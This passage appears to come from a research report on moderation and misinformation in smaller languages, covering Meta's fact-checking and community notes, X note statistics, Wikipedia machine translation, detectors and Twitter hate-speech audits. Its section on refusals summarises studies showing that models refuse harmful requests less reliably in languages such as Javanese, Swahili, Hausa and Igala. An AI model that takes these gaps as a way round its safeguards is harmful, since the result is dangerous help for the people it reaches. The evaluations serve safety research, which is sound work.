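This caution protects posts that a small edit has made accurate, but it probably also prevents matches between languages. Suppose a Kenyan fact-checker rates a Swahili post that falsely says a vaccine causes infertility. If the claim is in a photo, software can find copies whatever language the captions are in. But a Somali translation of a text post shares almost no words with the Swahili original, so software that looks for near-copies would miss it. Someone who reads Somali would have to find the translation and rate it separately. Meta does not explain how it treats translations, so this is an inference from its general rule.

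Software could match claims by meaning instead, but that relies on cross-lingual transfer, which is weakest in languages with little text. The model would also have to detect when a post denies the rumour, or it would put a "false" notice on the correction. The models in Ng and colleagues' tests had trouble with negation.

Google Search no longer shows snippets with a fact-checker's verdict beside a result, according to *The Great Retreat* (2026), a white paper from EFCSN, a European network of fact-checkers.

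### How many fact-checkers there are

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. The number of projects peaked at 464 in 2024. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census* that only ten projects started in 2025, while more than 30 stopped posting. The losses were spread fairly evenly across Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and new projects opened in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

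A language counts towards the 70 whether it has one small project or fifty large ones, and the census does not give totals for each language. The few totals by country suggest that coverage is uneven. The United States had 61 projects at the end of 2025, while India, with over four times the population and many more major languages, has about two dozen. In 2022 Meta had 11 partners in India covering 15 regional languages, according to its *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022), so at least one partner was working in more than one language.

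The number of projects can also fall more slowly than their output. Ryan (2025) found in *2025 census* that projects were down about 2% in the previous year's count, while fact-check articles were down about 6%.

Most of these organisations are small and short of money. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and more than a third had five or fewer. In 2025, 38% cut staff and 23% added staff. Three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and one in seven had $20,000 or less. Seventy-six percent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

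The real situation may be worse, because organisations that had already closed could not answer the survey. The survey covers only groups that have signed the network's code of principles, and it does not separate the results by language. More encouragingly, the share of organisations that publish in more than one language rose from 52.5% to 60.6% in a year, although for many the second language may be English.

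### Meta's programme at the end of 2026

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but still runs it elsewhere, in over 100 countries according to XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*. Media reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* indicate that Meta renewed its contracts for 2026 but paid less. The programme can cover a country without covering all its languages. For example, Meta had nobody to check posts in Kurdish for the 2024 election in Iraqi Kurdistan.

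In September 2026 Meta began testing community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People there can sign up to write and rate notes, but the notes are not yet public, and fact-checking continues. Meta wants notes to replace fact-checkers once it is confident that the notes work, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). It has given no date, but in the United States it ended its fact-checking programme about three weeks after it began testing notes. Brazil is not part of the test, and Meta has announced no changes for other countries.

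According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the feature supports English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Its test countries include Peru, Bolivia, Paraguay and Guatemala, where millions of people speak Quechua, Aymara, Guaraní or a Mayan language. A Spanish note could still appear under a Quechua post, but only if enough raters understood the post.

Losing Meta's money would badly hurt some fact-checking organisations. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2025, down from 46% the year before. About 32 of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey got more than half their income from Meta, and about 18 of those got more than three-quarters. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

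Fact-checking projects don't always close when Meta leaves, though. The number in the United States fell only from 65 to 61 in the year Meta left. American fact-checkers probably have more donors and paying readers than those in Nigeria or Iraq. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, has also reduced spending on media in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. The International Fact-Checking Network has awarded emergency grants of $30,000 each to 25 organisations, including some in Nigeria, Kosovo and Iraq. That is more than some organisations spend in a year, but only a small part of a larger one's budget.

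Fact-checkers who survived without Meta would also lose much of their reach. Meta shows a post to fewer people when fact-checkers rate it "false", but it does not limit the spread of a post that gets a community note. Notes can still reduce engagement with a post once users see them, according to some studies that the Oversight Board cites.

Notes might make up for some of this if they covered the same posts, but so far they mostly don't, even in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had checked since April 2025. He found that 3.0% had a note, compared with a rate of 20.5% for X's notes. Meta replied that notes now label twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers did. Both can be true because volunteers choose different posts from professionals, but this makes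 Meta's total weak evidence of whether the rumours that fact-checkers consider most harmful get an answer.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board took no position on whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers, but advised Meta to delay notes in any country whose language groups it could not adequately represent. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that by September the Board was asking Meta to keep fact-checking alongside notes.

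### Why a note needs both camps

Meta built its system on X's open-source algorithm, which looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall baseline is μ, and *i*ᵤ is how generous a particular rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ, both on a single line. After accounting for these, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and it determines whether the note is published. The software estimates these five values from past ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics.

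The software also penalizes large values, and the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the one on *f*ₙ. So if a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the software attributes most of their approval to that viewpoint. The table shows the effect on three invented notes with ten ratings each, assuming a baseline of 0.5, equally generous raters, and two camps at −1 and +1.

| Ratings received | Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | Viewpoint, *f*ₙ |
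|---|---|---|
| Five "helpful" from each camp | 0.49 | 0 |
| Five "helpful" from one camp, five "not helpful" from the other | 0 | −0.50 |
| Ten "helpful", all from one camp | 0.08 | −0.42 |

The last note has unanimous support but scores close to zero. With ratings from only one side, the software can't distinguish an excellent note from propaganda that pleases that side.

A small language can easily lack those ratings. Suppose that 1% of contributors rate each note and a fifth of contributors belong to one camp. With 10,000 contributors, a note gets about 100 ratings, 20 of them from the smaller camp. With 300 contributors, it gets about three, and often none from the smaller camp. New raters don't help immediately, because Meta ignores people's ratings until they have submitted ten, and the model places people with few ratings near the middle of the line, where they represent neither camp.

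Most proposed notes are not published, even with all languages counted together. Research cited by the Oversight Board found that X published 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, while 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. The published notes took 26 hours on average to appear, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6% of its notes.

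### Notes in Greek and other languages on X

Andreou and Sirivianos studied notes in smaller communities. They refitted the basic model to X's public data from June 2026, which contained 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, and picked out the notes in Greek script. They also made rougher counts for nine other language groups, using scripts and accented letters. The table shows a selection. The adjusted column gives an estimate of how many notes X would have published if each group's notes had received ratings in the same pattern as notes overall.

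| Group | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Portuguese (with much Spanish) | 411,056 | 33 | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| Turkish | 134,332 | 35 | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
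| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

X published 149 of the Greek notes. Half of all Greek notes had fewer than 20 ratings, compared with a third of notes overall. After the adjustment, the publication rate for Greek notes is statistically indistinguishable from the overall rate, so Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that Greek has too few raters and that the publication rule itself does not disadvantage it.

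That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Publication itself brings a note more ratings, so adjusting for ratings may remove part of a real disadvantage. The average also combines Greek notes that did worse than other notes with similar numbers of ratings and Greek notes that did better. Those that did worse had fewer than 100 ratings, as most Greek notes do.

Hindi does not fit the explanation. Hindi notes get almost as many ratings as the average note, yet X publishes fewer of them even after the adjustment. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is the topics, the mix of raters or something else.

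The number of notes differs far more between languages than the publication rate does. The rates in the table imply about 26,600 published notes in Japanese and about 210 in Hindi, which has several times as many speakers. The Hindi count includes only Devanagari script, but the many Hindi posts and notes in Latin script are unlikely to account for a difference that large. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, also found that participation in X's notes is highly uneven across languages. None of the ten groups is a sub-Saharan African language, so the Greek figures are only weak evidence of what to expect in Amharic or Hausa.

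Modeling disagreement along a single dimension may also suit some societies poorly. In X's data, adding a second dimension improved predictions of how people would rate notes. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this dimension as trust in institutions, though they did not measure trust directly. They found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Greek notes tend to divide people on this second dimension more than other notes do.

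The Oversight Board fears a more harmful error in countries divided by ethnicity, religion, language or caste. Two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a third group. The algorithm could treat their agreement as a sign of quality and publish a misleading note on a minority's legitimate post. The Board thinks this is plausible, but its only evidence is some examples from X in India.

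Small pools of raters are also easier to manipulate. The Board cites research on X's system in which a hostile 5 to 20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. In a language with 300 raters, that could be as few as 15 people.

### What AI adds for volunteers and fact-checkers

X now lets AI systems write notes. Meta told the Board that it has no plans to do so, although people may use AI to help them write. A language model could draft a thousand Greek notes in an afternoon, but there would still be too few raters, and each note would get less of their attention. AI writers therefore help most in languages with plenty of raters but too few people willing to write. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest using machine translation to let people rate notes in languages they don't read. That would address the shortage of raters if the translations were good enough.

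Professional fact-checkers have taken up AI quickly. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53% of organisations used it routinely in their work and 56% used it for translation. Translation could partly make up for the failure of automatic matching between languages, because a fact-checker in Kano can use it to search for an English or French check of a rumour circulating in Hausa. However, 37% of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle. This figure doesn't measure how often the tools make mistakes, but machine translation remains unreliable in some languages, as Abdullahi and colleagues found in Igbo.

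AI also adds to fact-checkers' work. The European Digital Media Observatory (2026) found that 252 of 1,605 European fact-checks in December 2025, a record 16%, dealt with AI-generated or AI-altered content.

### Fewer checks or worse checks?

There is much stronger evidence for a shortage of checks than for a difference in their quality. Kurdish had no fact-checkers for an election, and Hindi and Greek have very few published notes, but these counts don't show whether a check in a small language is more likely to be wrong. Organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network all follow a code that requires them to document their sources so that others can repeat the work. This is a reason to expect similar methods everywhere, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A note's publication doesn't measure accuracy either, since it shows only that raters from both camps found the note helpful.

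A shortage of fact-checks can mislead readers even if every published check is correct. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), whom Andreou and Sirivianos cite, found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to judge false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Someone who reads both English and Hausa posts might therefore trust a false Hausa post more because it has no warning.

A shortage of fact-checkers could also make notes worse over time. The Oversight Board points to research showing that fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes on X cite most. Stewart and colleagues found that notes relied on them only to a limited extent, but both findings can be true if notes cite a very wide range of sources. Meta requires every note to include a link. An English-speaking volunteer who loses one fact-checking site can usually link to a newspaper or a government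 database, but if the only fact-checker working in a smaller language closes, volunteers may have no reliable source in that language to cite.

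## What can AI now produce in smaller languages, and what has been found in circulation?

A language model can write thousands of short posts in Hindi or Swahili for a few dollars. Models write less reliably in languages such as Twi and Greenlandic, but well enough to mislead people who can't read those languages. Researchers have found a lot of machine-made text in small editions of Wikipedia. On social media, investigators have found individual campaigns and deepfakes, but no one appears to have published measurements of how much AI-generated content circulates in any low-resource language.

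### What a thousand posts cost

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so generating text costs more in languages that use more tokens per word. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025. If a short English post takes 50 tokens, 1,000 posts would cost 50 cents at that price. If Hindi takes about four times as many tokens, as it does with Qwen3's tokenizer, 1,000 Hindi posts would cost about $2.

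This estimate is rough, because GPT-5 has a different tokenizer and the sum leaves out instructions and any reasoning the model does before it answers. But it could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. A campaign with $100 could buy about 200,000 posts in English or 50,000 in Hindi, and a moderator who read 100 posts an hour would need 500 hours to read the Hindi ones. The extra cost matters to Hindi speakers who use these models every day, but it is too small to deter a propagandist. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer pays no fee per token.

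### How good the text is

Translation and speech software covers far more languages than moderation does. Google Translate added 110 languages in 2024, bringing its total to more than 240. In 2023, Meta released speech models that can read text aloud in over 1,100 languages, compared with about 80 for its older moderation systems. But Meta trained the speech models largely on readings of the New Testament, which contain few of the words used in a modern election.

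Quality varies widely between models and languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers assessed what four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. One model copied the prompt back in Twi and inserted unrequested Bible verses, perhaps because so much of the web text in small languages is religious. Another switched from Twi into French, Wolof or Yoruba and produced corrupted Amharic script. But a third model, Mistral, gave at least one coherent and grammatical answer in Swahili. These assessments cover only small models, and comparable ratings of the strongest models of 2026 in languages like Twi are hard to find.

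Translation quality also depends on the type of text. In the tests by Abdullahi and colleagues, Google Translate did much better on Igbo conversations than on formal policies in Igbo. Social media posts are closer to conversation, so machine translation may be good enough for a short rumour even in a language where it still garbles legal documents.

Fluent text can also contain errors that a native speaker would not notice. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes paid contributors who used AI to translate existing articles into other languages. Some translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others included paragraphs based on unrelated material. Unlike broken Twi, which mainly deceives people who don't know Twi, an invented paragraph in good Swahili can deceive Swahili speakers, so an editor has to check the sources as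 well as the language to catch it.

People make translation errors as well. Native speakers reviewed 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from a safety test that was supposed to have native translations, and found noticeable problems in 11% of them.

### How often models refuse harmful requests

That review was part of a Stanford study of refusals, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek 315 requests, most of them harmful, in English and nine other languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They tested each model at up to four settings that control how random its answers are, for a total of 61 configurations, and ran every request ten times in each configuration.

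GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses. A response counted as safe only if it refused the harmful part of the request. Two of the researchers checked 300 responses, and their judgements matched the grades 93% and 97% of the time. Average refusal rates across all ten languages ranged from 72% for one configuration of xAI's Grok to 98% for one configuration of Anthropic's Claude.

A refusal rate can't show why a model failed. The model may be careless in every language, the language may make all requests harder to recognise, or something may be wrong with one request in one language. To separate these causes, the researchers adapted a method from educational testing, which estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Their formula is

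probability of a safe response = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language. On the other side, β is how hard the request is to refuse in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the gap specific to that request in that language. The last term, α, is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

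In an invented case where α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model refuses 88% of the time in English. If another language adds a general difficulty of 0.3, the rate falls to 85%. If the request also has its own gap of 1.5 in that language, the rate falls to 55%. More safety training in the language might fix the first drop, but a developer would have to look at the individual request to understand the second.

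Six of the 16 models refused least often in English, although researchers had generally expected models to refuse less often in low-resource languages. OpenAI's models often fitted that expectation, with their lowest refusal rates in Swahili or Javanese. Of the 61 configurations, 22 refused least often in English. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. The count by model is more informative because a model behaves similarly at each setting.

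The Grok models refused 78% of requests in English, 85% in both Javanese and Swahili, and 88% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models had failed to understand the smaller languages and so had nothing harmful to offer. They found signs of this in about 4% of Grok's Javanese responses, 2% of its Swahili ones and under 1% of its Bengali ones. Leaving those out changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers have no firm explanation for the reversal. They repeated the test with a second set of requests and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. But fewer of these were Grok's and more were OpenAI's, so a model's weakest language seems to depend partly on what testers ask it.

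Models were also less consistent in the low-resource languages. In Bengali, Javanese and Swahili, they more often refused a request on some attempts and answered it on others. Tests that collect only one answer per request, as many published tests do, are therefore less reliable in these languages.

Even after accounting for overall differences in refusal between the languages, 44% of the requests compared were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali. These gaps tended to be largest for requests about physical matters, such as theft and weapons, and smaller for requests about discrimination.

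Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but a few bad translations caused some of the most extreme results. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, which a model has little reason to refuse. Native speakers also reviewed 30 well-translated requests with very large gaps and saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

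The study mostly tested the cheaper versions of commercial models, some of which are now old. It also tested no language with as little available text as Twi or Igala. Two of its ten languages, Javanese and Bengali, each have tens of millions of speakers or more.

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested languages closer to that end of the scale, including Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. In January 2026 he sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in each language. The table shows the approximate refusal rates he found beside those for Grok.

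| Language | Grok models (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Faruna) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | about 90% |
| Bengali | 88% | not tested |
| Javanese | 85% | not tested |
| Swahili | 85% | not tested |
| Yoruba | not tested | about 55% |
| Igbo | not tested | about 50% |
| Hausa | not tested | about 40% |
| Igala | not tested | about 35% |

Faruna's figures probably exaggerate the gap. He detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a longer refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. He also worded the English requests differently from the local-language ones, which may account for part of the drop. With 14 requests, a measured rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 61%.

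The Stanford study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every Gemini configuration in it refused at least 88% of requests on average across the ten languages. Either the model is much weaker in Hausa and Igala than in Swahili and Bengali, or much of the gap Faruna found comes from his method. Running the Stanford requests in Hausa, with Hausa speakers grading the answers, would help settle which.

Oppong and colleagues took a different approach and looked for signs of refusal inside small open models. The researchers averaged the numbers that represent harmful English prompts inside a model, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and treated the difference as the model's English refusal signal. They then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained. If *e* is the English difference and *a* the African one, the share retained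 is

(*e* · *a*) ÷ (*e* · *e*),

which is 100% if the African-language prompts produce the full English signal.

For literal translations, the share was under 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results, and negative in six. The exception was Llama, Meta's open model, which retained 27% in Swahili. Native speakers also found that Llama refused harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other African languages. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture had no consistent effect.

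The paper also reports a calculated probability of about 1% that the models would begin a response with one of a list of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. This is not a refusal rate, because a model can refuse in other words. The broken Amharic output may also have distorted the internal measurements. A weak signal is not very surprising, since developers had not specifically trained models of this size to be safe in African languages.

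Weak refusals matter most where a model also writes the language well. A small model that fills its Twi with Bible verses is of little use to a propagandist, even if it complies with every request. In Swahili, however, Mistral gave the coherent answer mentioned above in response to a harmful request. Anyone can download such a model, and no company can then see how they use it.

Refusals also can't prevent much of the content that troubles moderators. A request for fifty enthusiastic posts about a candidate looks like ordinary campaign work, and nothing in it shows whether fifty fake accounts will publish them. A model that refused every plainly harmful request in Hausa could still write these posts.

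### The Greenlandic Wikipedia and what followed

The clearest case of machine text overwhelming a small language comes from Wikipedia, where most contributors probably meant well and nobody needed to get around an AI model's refusal. Wikimedia's Language Committee, the volunteer body that decides which languages have their own editions, estimates that Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the committee's decision of 12 September 2025 to close the Greenlandic edition.

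According to the decision, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Other people had created articles with software, first with experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later with tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The one active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete the worst of them.

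Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, describes Greenlandic Wikipedia pages with meaningless words and absurd factual errors. Many looked like Greenlandic to outsiders, which helps explain why they stayed up. Wikipedia relies on readers to fix mistakes, but hardly any visitors to these pages could read Greenlandic and also wanted to edit. An edition with a thousand active editors can correct a bad translation in an afternoon, but this one had a single person checking pages that anyone with a translation tool could add.

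The committee feared that the site would misrepresent the language and saw that people in Greenland viewed the project negatively. It ordered any remaining content moved to the Incubator, where communities build trial editions. The move made some legitimate articles less prominent along with the nonsense, but the committee judged that no community existed to maintain them.

An edition can leave the Incubator if speakers want it. Nawat, an Indigenous language spoken mainly in El Salvador, received its own Wikipedia in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). The project was dormant for years until a group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. Nawat has far fewer speakers than Greenlandic, so the number of speakers does not determine whether an edition survives.

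*MIT Technology Review* reported that volunteers on other small editions, in four African languages, estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The estimates are informal, but the volunteers know the editions well.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles on selected topics and flagged those that bots had created or heavily edited, as well as those made with Wikipedia's translation tool. It flagged 41.5% of the Swahili articles (44 of 106), 15% of the Hindi ones and 13% of the Vietnamese ones. The share was 7% or less in most European editions.

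The count measures how much an edition relies on certain kinds of automation, not how many of the Swahili articles are bad. People who use Wikipedia's translation tool can correct the draft before they publish it, and bots wrote simple articles long before chatbots existed. The count also leaves out text that people pasted in from ChatGPT or Google Translate, so the actual share of AI text could be higher or lower.

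Eurac Research warns of a "doom loop", in which bad translations on Wikipedia become training data for the next translation system, which then translates even worse. Bad translations probably do end up in training data, because Wikipedia and the Bible supply most of the web text in many small languages. But evidence that they make the next system worse is missing. Testing this would require training two systems, one with the bad Greenlandic pages and one without, and comparing their translations. Developers can filter out pages they know to be bad, and closing the Greenlandic edition makes its bad pages easier to avoid.

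In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia responded by banning the use of language models to write articles, with exceptions for copy-editing and for translation from other editions. Editors also restricted some of the paid translators whose work 404 Media described. The smallest editions have very few people to enforce rules like these.

### Campaigns and deepfakes on social media

Evidence from social media consists mostly of individual cases. The Kurdish election recording was probably a deepfake. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently from the Philippines, that used ChatGPT to write large numbers of political comments in English and Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. The same report described scammers who wrote recruitment messages in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole.

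In the same month, Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, found dozens of AI-generated campaign videos in Bengali, many showing invented voters praising a party. These videos are harder to judge than a forged recording because a party may use actors in its advertisements, and some viewers may have realised that the speakers were not real. If a platform removed every AI-generated campaign video, it would take down legitimate political speech, but ignoring them would let a party fake popular support.

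These cases show that people now use AI for deception in smaller languages, but not how often. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and it can't follow someone who switches to an open one. Fact-checkers find only what circulates in the languages they read. If no campaign has come to light in Tigrinya, there may have been none, or nobody may have been looking.

The European Digital Media Observatory's record 16% is closer to evidence of a trend, but it measures AI content as a share of the claims that European fact-checkers chose to examine. It can rise because AI content is spreading or because fact-checkers find it more interesting. It also combines large and small languages.

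Researchers have trouble doing better because platforms hold the data. Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin (2026) edited a special journal issue on online safety in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific. In *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World*, they report that 11 of the 59 proposals they received were about content moderation, and none of the 11 led to a published paper. They attribute this mainly to the researchers' limited access to platform data.

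### Can detectors find AI text in these languages?

Researchers could measure the volume of AI text without the platforms' help if software could reliably recognise it, and they have begun to do this on the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, consist of text that AI wrote or edited. The share has grown more slowly on bilingual pages than on English-only pages. It was 2.2 percentage points lower on bilingual pages in February 2023 and 12.7 points lower by August 2026. The study's language categories are coarse, so it reveals little about any one small language.

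By contrast, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the detector Pangram flagged AI use more often in non-English articles than in English ones. The researchers considered whether Pangram might be detecting machine translation. A detector may flag both a story written by a chatbot and one that a newspaper wrote in English and translated into Spanish with software, though the two practices are quite different.

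The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a newspaper's Spanish section is very different from an average bilingual web page. But both depend on the detector working equally well in every language. Outside English, the web study understates the amount of AI text if the detector misses more of it, and the newspaper study overstates the amount if the detector wrongly flags more human writing.

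A small rise in a detector's false-positive rate would make its flags much less reliable. Pangram flagged only five of 4,344 newspaper articles from 2022, almost all of them published before ChatGPT's release, so its false-positive rate on such articles is about 0.1%. If 10% of the articles in a language are AI-generated and a detector catches 90% of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about 99% of the articles it flags are AI-generated. With a rate of 5%, a third of the flagged articles would be human-written.

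Few tests have checked which of these cases applies to a language like Swahili or Igbo. *TSM-Bench* (2026) is a step in that direction because it tests detectors on Wikipedia text in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. All its human text predates ChatGPT, so that sample is unlikely to contain AI text. *TSM-Bench* also excludes stubs, bot-edited text and passages without a reference. These precautions are sensible, but they remove the kind of page that filled the Greenlandic edition. A detector that does well on long, referenced articles in a medium-sized edition might fail on a page with only three broken sentences.

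Since October 2026, all Wikipedia editions have also warned users who paste in text carrying hidden metadata from a major chatbot. This check should work as well in Twi as in English because the software doesn't have to interpret the words. It won't catch text that someone has retyped or stripped of its metadata, and it probably won't catch text from Google Translate, the tool that the Language Committee named when it closed the Greenlandic edition.

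## When does cheaper generation widen the gap in moderation?

Cheap generation is most likely to widen the gap where a language has a fixed number of reviewers, a classifier that ranks harmful posts poorly, and so few posts that one campaign can fill much of what people see. It matters less where a platform can act on accounts or copied files, or where hardly anyone sees the new posts. No study appears to have measured the gap widening. The argument relies on a pre-ChatGPT audit of Twitter, some arithmetic, and newer data on how AI content spreads.

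### What Twitter left up in 2022

The audit is by Tonneau and colleagues, whose figures for prevalence and reviewing capacity appeared earlier. They started with all 375 million public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. They drew 540,000 tweets from these in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, with extra samples from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's definition of hate speech.

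Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The researchers could not tell which of the other 20% Twitter had removed and which users had deleted themselves. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. Tweets calling for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and popular ones were, if anything, less likely to.

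The removal rate for hateful tweets ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, but the samples contained so few of them that this difference could also be due to chance. The audit therefore found no clear gap between languages in what Twitter removed. When a platform barely enforces a rule in any language, the gap between languages can't be large.

To find out what Twitter could have done, the researchers then tested widely used open classifiers, Google's Perspective API, and GPT-5.1. None reached both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 found most of the hate only by flagging a great many acceptable tweets. Many of the classifiers' false alarms were tweets that swore at or insulted someone without attacking a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

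The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a platform can have people read the highest-scoring tweets and make the decisions. How well this works depends on the language. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.005, the best classifier for French scored 0.31 and the best for Turkish scored 0.02.

### What more reviewers would cost

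To see how far human review could go, the researchers simulated it. The number of tweets a team can review in a day is

moderators × tweets read per hour × hours worked ÷ readers per tweet.

The simulated moderators started with tweets that had both a high hate score and many early likes, replies and shares. The researchers used this early engagement to estimate exposure, and assumed that moderators acted quickly and recognised all the hate they read. At the staffing levels X reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German, and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

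Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would require about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German alone about $21 million. For comparison, British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover, and the German law in force at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million. The cost for all eight languages falls to 1.3% of revenue if one person reads each tweet instead of three, and reads twice as fast as assumed.

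Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. The evidence for this is good in English and German but weaker for the eight languages together, because the 7.9% estimate is not reliably below the British limit and is above the EU's limit of 6%. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total, and the classifiers rank hate poorly in both. A platform can make up for poor ranking by paying more people to read posts, so technical limits still raise the cost of moderation.

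All eight languages in the audit are large. The researchers chose languages that were popular on Twitter and already had at least one academic hate speech dataset, which excludes most of the languages this report covers. Any conclusions about Amharic or Quechua are therefore inferences. The ranking would probably be worse in those languages, but there would also be fewer posts to read.

The results for Turkish may be the best available evidence of how a tool performs in a language it supports poorly. *HateDay* used tweets from the same day with a broader definition of hate. Reviewing the top 10% of tweets would catch 70 to 90% of the hate in most of the languages and countries it covered, but only 40% in Turkish, which Perspective does not officially support.

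Even this level of ranking may soon be harder to get. Perspective was the best publicly available ranking tool in all eight languages of the audit, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will shut it down on 31 December 2026, as its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms. Large platforms have their own classifiers, so the closure will mainly affect smaller sites and researchers. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as the loss of a shared measurement tool.

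### What happens when volume doubles

This example applies the audit's ranking result to a hypothetical language with a million posts a day, 2,900 of them hateful. If half of the hateful posts are in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, moderators have to read 32,000 posts to find them. That takes 32 moderators, assuming each reviews 1,000 posts a day. In a second hypothetical language of the same size, a worse classifier puts half of the hateful posts in the top 10%, so finding them takes 100 moderators. The result for Turkish in *HateDay* was slightly worse than in this second case.

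The table shows how many moderators it takes to find half of the hateful posts at different post volumes. The last two rows assume that the classifier scores new posts the same way it scores existing posts of the same kind.

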